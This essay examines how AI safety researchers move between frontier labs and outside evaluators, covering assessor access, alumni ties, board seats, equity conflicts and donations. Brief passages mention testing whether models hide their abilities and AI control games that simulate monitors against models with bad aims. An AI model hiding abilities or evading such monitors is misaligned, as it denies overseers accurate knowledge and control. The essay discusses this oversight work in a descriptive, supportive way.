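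Mowshowitz also criticizes the four assessments because none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Finding a dangerous tendency in a model is valuable, but it does not reveal whether staff skipped a test or an executive overruled them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before its agreement with OpenAI, had warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. OpenAI's pilots are real progress on testing finished models, but they are still well short of what METR has at Anthropic.

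### Whether alumni ties open doors

Comparing METR with other assessors gives only limited support to the idea that labs prefer to let in former employees. METR's own success could suggest such a preference, since one former OpenAI researcher leads it and another founded the nonprofit it grew out of.

| Organisation | Founders' earlier work | Closest access announced in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
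| METR | Barnes worked at OpenAI and with DeepMind | Employee-like at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI |
| AVERI | Brundage worked at OpenAI | None |
| Goodfire | Tom McGrath worked at Google DeepMind; the other founders came from a software start-up | Embedded at OpenAI |
| Transluce | Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann came from universities, though Steinhardt had spent a short time at OpenAI | Embedded at OpenAI for six weeks |
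| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn came from university research | Embedded at OpenAI for four months |
| SecureBio | Kevin Esvelt is a biologist at MIT | Review of one chapter of a risk report at Anthropic |

Of the two organisations most clearly founded by lab alumni, METR has the best access of any group, while AVERI has no announced place in either scheme, partly because it is newer and leaves most audits to others. Apollo had no founder from a frontier lab, yet its agreement with OpenAI is at least as detailed as METR's. METR's founder, Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, so if her history there counted for much, METR should have done better with the company than Apollo did.

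Anthropic gives METR its best terms. Barnes never worked there, but several of Anthropic's founders were at OpenAI when she was, so she may have personal ties to the company through former colleagues.

An outside group's earlier work with a lab predicts its access better than its founder's career does. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports during the previous year, and Apollo had tested OpenAI's models and written papers with its staff. Anthropic also says it wants evaluators with expertise in how tests go wrong, which earlier work of this kind would show. SecureBio has a shorter record with Anthropic, a narrower subject and the weakest access terms in the table.

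An alumni founder may make more difference when an organisation is just starting and has no track record. Barnes's team tested early versions of GPT-4 and an Anthropic model before evaluation organisations were common, but its access was modest. METR later recalled that the team had said it would need to test the final version of GPT-4 and do its own fine-tuning, or extra training, before it could judge the model reliably. Apollo started in 2023 without a founder from the labs and was testing OpenAI's unreleased models by 2025. Starting may have been easier for Apollo because METR had already shown labs that outsiders could keep a secret.

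Ties to a lab can also count against an assessor. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Someone who recently left Anthropic with shares that are hard to sell would therefore not qualify to assess it. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, and its protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

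Six organisations are too few to separate the effect of a founder's background from those of experience, subject and timing, and all six have succeeded to some degree. A better test would compare them with the groups that labs turned down, to see whether those groups had fewer lab alumni. Only the labs have a full list of those groups, because they choose their own assessors.

### Paul Christiano's board seat

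Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded ARC, where METR began. He now has a more powerful channel into OpenAI than any of the assessors. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security throughout OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Through the committee, Christiano will be able to see Transluce's full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public report. The committee also hears disputes that OpenAI and Transluce cannot resolve. He has built similar tests and knows how OpenAI's researchers worked, which can help him interpret the results, although he had left the company years before he joined the board. He can also raise an outsider's doubts with people who have authority over the company. Neither exchange would appear in the citation counts that economists use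 to study reverse knowledge flow.

He cannot pass on what he learns as a friend on Signal might, because directors have a duty to protect confidential information. A dispute involving METR could also put him in an awkward position, and he would have to decide whether to step aside. As an observer on the company's board, he can question decisions but not vote on them.

The Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, attributes the appointment to Christiano's technical judgement and experience in government. Other qualified people have never worked at OpenAI, and Christiano's earlier job there may have made it easier for the board to trust him. The board also knew that he was willing to leave and to say publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which would make him a less convenient choice for a company that only wanted reassurance.

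This communication depends on one person, so it would end if he resigned or if the board replaced him with someone less familiar with the research. It is easier to renew contracts with four assessors than to find another person with his knowledge and contacts.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which both bodies test its models. A CAISI adviser who also sat on OpenAI's board could in theory tell the government what the company was hiding, or tell the company what the government planned to test. To prevent this, Christiano will take no part at CAISI in anything related to OpenAI, or in the evaluation of any company's models. The rule protects OpenAI's rivals, who might otherwise hesitate to show CAISI an unreleased model.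 It also deprives the government of his help with evaluating frontier models, which was a large part of his work there.

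## What is gained and lost when a safety researcher leaves

Most moves in the field take someone away from other useful work. When a safety researcher leaves a lab, whether the field gains depends on how valuable their work there was, what they do instead and who takes their place.

### A simple sum

The net gain from a departure can be written as:

O − I + R

Here O is the value of the researcher's work outside the lab, I is the value of the work they would have done at the lab, and R is the value of a replacement's work there. Nobody can measure these values, but invented numbers can show how the answer depends on them.

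Suppose a tester studies whether models hide abilities, and needs unreleased models to do it well. A year of this work is worth 10 at the lab but only 4 at a nonprofit that can test only public models. The lab hires a less experienced replacement, whose work is worth 5. The net effect of the move is 4 − 10 + 5 = −1, a slight loss. If the nonprofit gets access to unreleased models, the tester's work there is worth 8 and the net effect is +3. The move is therefore worthwhile on average if the chance of getting access is better than one in four.

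A theorist who proves things about training methods needs less from a lab. Suppose a year of theory is worth 7 outside the lab but 5 inside, because urgent problems with current models keep interrupting it. The lab doesn't look for another theorist, and whoever gets the post adds 1 to safety. Leaving therefore adds 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 to safety.

That answer is based on the theorist having equally good tools in both places. AI models now do a good deal of mathematics, and labs may keep the best ones to themselves for months. The sum turns negative if the lab's tools make the theorist more than 60% more productive, and it would fall to −2 if an unreleased model doubled the theorist's productivity there.

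| | Outside work (O) | Inside work (I) | Replacement (R) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, public models only | 4 | 10 | 5 | −1 |
| Tester, unreleased models outside | 8 | 10 | 5 | +3 |
| Theorist, same tools in both places | 7 | 5 | 1 | +3 |
| Theorist, much better tools at the lab | 7 | 10 | 1 | −2 |

Resolution has reason to worry about access, the last row of the table, because its founders expect most of their impact to come from automating research. A large theory nonprofit like Resolution therefore depends on it more than a lone mathematician does.

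The sum also overstates what the replacement adds, because it ignores the work they would have done elsewhere. Kahn notes that AI companies often lure qualified auditors away with lucrative offers. If the tester's replacement gave up nonprofit work worth 3, the field gains only 2 from the hire, and even the tester with access to unreleased models adds nothing by leaving. The outside job needs the same correction, because a nonprofit that would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good gains much less than 8.

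### Reasons to work outside

Irving says he misjudged what he would gain and lose by leaving DeepMind. He had believed that most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside a lab, a view he calls "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*. Labs do have an advantage in some research, and he thinks their staff can easily start to see that research as the important part of the field. Shared tastes and "a dose of groupthink" add to the effect, so the labs' safety efforts fall within a fairly narrow range of strategies.

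His best example of useful outside work is AI control, the study of ways to stop a model from doing damage even if its aims are bad. When AISI started on it, no developer had such defences. AISI's researchers simulated them in games where one team built defences and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose. Irving does not say that the games led to the monitors, but outsiders were able to begin this work before the labs had any defences to give them access to.

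A narrow range of strategies is most dangerous when they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose the labs' shared approach has a 20% chance of working, and one more researcher would raise that to 21%. If that researcher instead pursued an unrelated approach with only a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of the two works would rise to 24%. This is a strong argument for variety only if the unusual approach's chance is really 5% and not 0.1%, and nobody knows how to estimate that for most alignment theory.

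Irving was about to start a nonprofit when he wrote this, so he had an interest in believing it. OpenAI has less reason to promote outside research, but it agrees with part of his argument. When it announced its gift to the Alignment Project, it said that labs have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry, and that independent work would be especially important if today's main methods stop working as AI advances. It made an exception for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. OpenAI and Irving therefore draw roughly the same line between testers and theorists.

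Irving's co-founders at Resolution share his worry about uniformity. They accept that a lab might promise a newcomer freedom to try something different, but say it can be hard to escape the pull of urgent work on current models. The founders expect the same pull at Resolution, and hope to resist it by building variety into its culture from the start and supporting other independent groups.

Their other reason for independence is that they "might need to yell" if they find only obstacles. Lab staff can also raise an alarm. NDTV Profit reported in August 2026 that more than 1,100 researchers at top labs had signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development. But signing a petition with a thousand colleagues is safer than announcing alone that your employer's main safety method has failed. The October dismissals at OpenAI will have made some people more cautious, whatever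 the real reason for them.

Freedom to speak helps researchers most when their evidence is already public. If Resolution proves that a training method cannot work under certain assumptions, anyone who knows the mathematics can check the proof. A tester who has left a lab can speak freely, but confidentiality still covers the results that would persuade people. So this reason for leaving, like the argument about variety, is stronger for theorists than for testers.

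### Reasons to work inside

Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction. A philosopher, he spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he wrote about the risk of AI systems seeking power. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he took a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that sets out how it should behave. Only people at the company can write that document, though outsiders can criticise it.

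Carlsmith also wanted firsthand experience of what he had long written about from a distance. He had worked out a broad plan for solving the alignment problem and wanted to learn what it would take to put it into practice, and what he had missed. Researchers who leave labs take this kind of inside knowledge with them, so a few years at a lab can make their later work outside it more valuable.

He takes the objections seriously. The first is that the job itself may do little good, because better instructions would help little with models that ignore them, and those models may pose most of the danger. He has some sympathy for this, but he thinks a model could also cause a catastrophe while doing what its instructions permit, and that the cases between clear obedience and clear disobedience may matter a lot.

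A broader objection is that Anthropic does more harm than good by speeding up the race to build advanced AI. If so, a safety researcher who strengthens the company could do harm too, which would make the term I in the sum negative. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, because a frontier lab can do some things better than others can, such as studying the most advanced models and publishing credible evidence of danger. He is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also argues that a person can do good inside a harmful organisation if their own work counteracts the harm.

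He acknowledges the weak point in a footnote, where he says he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when it would seriously hurt the company's business. Publishing a worrying test result may do a lab's business little harm, but dropping out of the race would destroy nearly all of it. The argument for working inside a lab is less convincing the more it relies on influencing decisions like dropping out.

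Some people think safety researchers should focus on slowing or stopping AI development, and that they can do this better from outside the labs because companies will resist. Carlsmith supports global restraint but does not think everyone should work on it, because restraint mostly provides time, and someone has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. He also points out that a lab can help bring about restraint by supporting regulation or sharing evidence that its models are dangerous.

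A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Carlsmith's essay reads like a justification for not taking the job. Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and says no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The reader thought Carlsmith should campaign for an international treaty instead. Another reader answered that Carlsmith and the first reader simply disagreed about how strong the objections were.

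The suggestion about a treaty does expose a gap in Carlsmith's essay. He says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chooses not to explain his thinking on that. The essay covers the value of working inside a lab in detail but leaves out the value of the outside work, so readers can't use it to compare the two.

He has no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety. He calls it a real concern and accepts that he is adding to it. For people thinking of leaving, the concentration also means that their departure would be a smaller loss at Anthropic than at a company with hardly any safety researchers, because a lab with a large safety staff can spare one more easily than a lab with three.

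Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated over his freedom to write. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can publish anything else without approval if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informed. If he wrote much less than he wanted to, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

Nicholas Carlini's decision is a closer test, because he had worked out what leaving the labs would involve. He studies how attackers can make machine-learning models fail or leak data. After seven years at Google he considered founding a security nonprofit, for which he had several interested funders, and briefly thought about applying for a faculty post. He chose Anthropic instead, initially for a year. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, gives three reasons:

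- At a company that trains large models, he could influence their design before release.
- He is better at doing technical work than at advising others, which is much of what professors and nonprofit directors do.
- He could leave Anthropic after two months if it went badly, but would owe a nonprofit or a university two or three years.

The reason about design applies to the tester in the table. His work helps only if the company acts on what he finds, but a flaw fixed before release never reaches the public, and few outsiders see a model early enough to get flaws fixed by then. The reason about skills is easy to overlook in general arguments about where people should work. A brilliant experimenter who spends the week raising money and managing staff may get less research done outside a company than inside one, even with access to the same models.

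The calculation leaves out reversibility, which matters when all the numbers are guesses. Someone who can't tell which job is better should lean towards the choice that is easier to reverse, which isn't always staying at a lab. Madry was back at OpenAI within six months, so a senior researcher may find leaving as easy to undo as staying. Lab jobs can also become harder to leave as shares vest and a researcher gets used to the computing power.

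Carlini left Google DeepMind because its leadership had made it harder to get papers approved, and he says he published only by forcing his papers through. He expected Anthropic to favor sharing security research. He admits that he had special treatment and that others might not get the same assurances. The value of working inside a lab therefore depends on the lab and the researcher. A famous researcher who can publish may do more good at a company than at a nonprofit, but this may not be true for a junior colleague whose results stay in internal reports.

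Jacob Tsimerman was at first an even clearer example of the case for working inside a lab. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he would leave the University of Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* cites his comment to the Toronto Star that the best place for him to do this work was directly within a machine-learning lab.

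In an interview summarised in Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), he said he made the move partly because events were moving so fast that this was the time to get involved. He described current safety practice as asking a model to be nice, checking whether it is, and more or less stopping there if it stays nice for long enough. He wanted stricter tests in which a model cannot take certain actions until some condition holds. Even then, he did not want to leave the checking to companies. He thought governments and international bodies should examine every model before release, using tests that they constantly update and debate in public.

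In September he and Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, founded a nonprofit called the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. According to Jackson in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, he did this instead of taking the OpenAI job, so he no longer belongs on the list of professors whom the labs hired in 2026. The institute is recruiting dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. Its first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, and its first research term starts in January.

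Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the institute aims to develop precise, reusable methods for quantifying AI's risks. Tsimerman, its scientific director, plans to work with OpenAI and other labs, so he may still get some of what he hoped to find inside one.

His remark in July is now weak support for the idea that labs are the best place for safety work, since he acted on it for less than two months. His reversal is not strong evidence against the idea either, because the institute has yet to produce any research. But it does show how quickly the alternatives to working at a lab can improve. A professor working alone with no budget for staff might reasonably prefer OpenAI, but might change their mind if given $10 million and a team of theorists.

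### Assumptions that leave with people

Someone who leaves a lab to check or challenge its work may still think like its staff. Irving admits that he still had his "AI lab blinders" on when he left DeepMind. Although he knew he had chosen a different kind of employer, he did not notice an assumption he had brought with him.

Shared assumptions matter most in evaluation, where they can make a second test add little to the first. If a lab's test misses a dangerous ability one time in five, and an independent outside test misses it equally often, both will miss it only one time in 25. But if the outside evaluator trained at the lab and makes the same mistake about how to draw out a model's abilities, the second test will tend to miss the ability whenever the first does. Two clean results would then give the public little more reason for confidence than one.

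Researchers who leave the labs do not necessarily join people who think differently. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which retells a New York Times article about the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says some people regard Berkeley's safety community as an echo chamber. Its members share houses, work in the same building and make the same grim predictions. Mike Winer, a physicist who joined ARC in 2024, has found that the people who understand the technology best are also the most frightened.

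The fear Winer sees around him is partly a result of who chose to join the field, since people who think the danger is small rarely give up a career in physics to work on it. He may still be right. A researcher who moves from a San Francisco lab to a Berkeley nonprofit could go years without a serious argument about whether AI is likely to kill everyone, but would probably have one in the first week at a university department. Duvenaud and Aaronson returned to colleagues with no particular stake in AI safety, which may be an underrated benefit of their moves.

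### Shares and donations

Equity is a more visible tie. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, so barring all shareholders would leave audits short-staffed. They recommend that the lead auditor hold no shares in the company under audit and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. This is more lenient than Anthropic's rule for its own evaluators. They also assume that disclosure is enough for junior team members, who often do the detailed work the lead auditor relies on.

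Readers of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong debated how much equity distorts judgement. One asked why Carlsmith would accept equity, arguing that someone who helps assess Claude should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom, but said he would keep reconsidering.

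An Anthropic employee replied that equity had little effect on their own decisions compared with friends, status and a stable job. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The disagreement matters for researchers who leave a lab because they give up the job and face less social pressure, but may keep their shares. If the employee is right, leaving removes most of the bias, but if equity influences people more than they notice, a former employee with a large holding may be nearly as compromised as a current one.

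Owning shares might make a warning more believable, because the speaker would lose money if people acted on it. One participant thought shares added credibility only among colleagues. Outsiders find it hard to tell what is in a company's interest, and many already suspect that talk of extinction is advertising. A former employee who wants to persuade the public is probably better off owning no shares.

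Accounting researchers have studied companies whose leaders used to work for the company's auditor. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, found that companies employing a former partner of their auditor as an officer or director reported larger abnormal accruals, accounting adjustments beyond what the business would normally explain, which can be a sign of manipulated profits. These companies were also unusually likely to only just meet analysts' forecasts. Lennox (2005), in *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, found that companies whose executives had worked for their audit firm were more likely to get clean audit opinions. But 71.3% of those ties arose when an auditor took a job with a client, the reverse of a researcher leaving a lab to evaluate it. Balesni's move from Apollo Research to OpenAI, whose models Apollo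 tests, is a closer match. Later evidence is more reassuring. Christensen, Omer and colleagues (2019), in *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee*, found better audits where a former partner sat on the client's audit committee, which oversees the audit. Such companies were 21% less likely to misstate their results, according to Accounting Today's *Audit committees not compromised by Big Four alumni, says study*. The effect of a tie seems to depend on what the person's new job rewards, so a former lab employee whose job is to find the lab's mistakes might do it better because they know the lab.

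Lab money can reach an outside organisation even if the organisation's staff have sold their own lab shares. According to the LessWrong discussion, Anthropic adds three dollars to every dollar that relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their equity. For later employees, it adds one dollar to every dollar, on up to a quarter. An early employee who gave away $2 million in shares could send $8 million to charities.

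Brundage says AVERI's donors from the labs are alumni and "non-executive employees". Excluding executives keeps out the people who decide whether a company submits to an audit. The remaining donors may still own shares, but they are paying for closer scrutiny of their current or former employers, which suggests they are not trying to protect the share price. Five companies have offered AVERI free use of their models, so it would still have the other offers if one company took offence and withdrew.

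The AI Underwriting Company, another of AVERI's donors, writes standards for AI and, as Brundage told Kahn, values audits as a way to check whether companies meet them. It would benefit if audits became common. That interest fits AVERI's mission much better than a lab's would, but it could still influence AVERI's advice on which standards auditors should use.

OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project is larger but less closely linked to anyone's judgement of OpenAI. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the fund began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and has since grown to £27 million and made its first 60 grants. OpenAI's gift was worth about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. The project also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its backers, alongside governments and charities.

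OpenAI says its money has no influence on who gets a grant and only lets the fund support more projects that had already passed review. That is plausible for this round, because outside experts had assessed a large pool of proposals before the gift. Later rounds are harder to judge. If the fund hopes for another £5.6 million, it has a reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI, and applicants may guess what OpenAI would like without being told.

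OpenAI also had a link to the fund before it gave any money. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported at the launch that Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, was on the fund's advisory board. The advisory board also includes independent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, and advisers to a fund don't necessarily choose its grants. The risk is lower still for this kind of work, since a mathematician funded to study complexity theory has little opportunity to flatter OpenAI.

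Some nonprofits decide in advance how much money they will take from AI labs. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* caps revenue from commercial AI developers, and from charities acting for them, at 10% of the organisation's annual total. A cap like this lets a nonprofit work with the labs and still survive if all of them stop paying. It does less to limit donations from individual lab employees, which can add up to far more than 10%.
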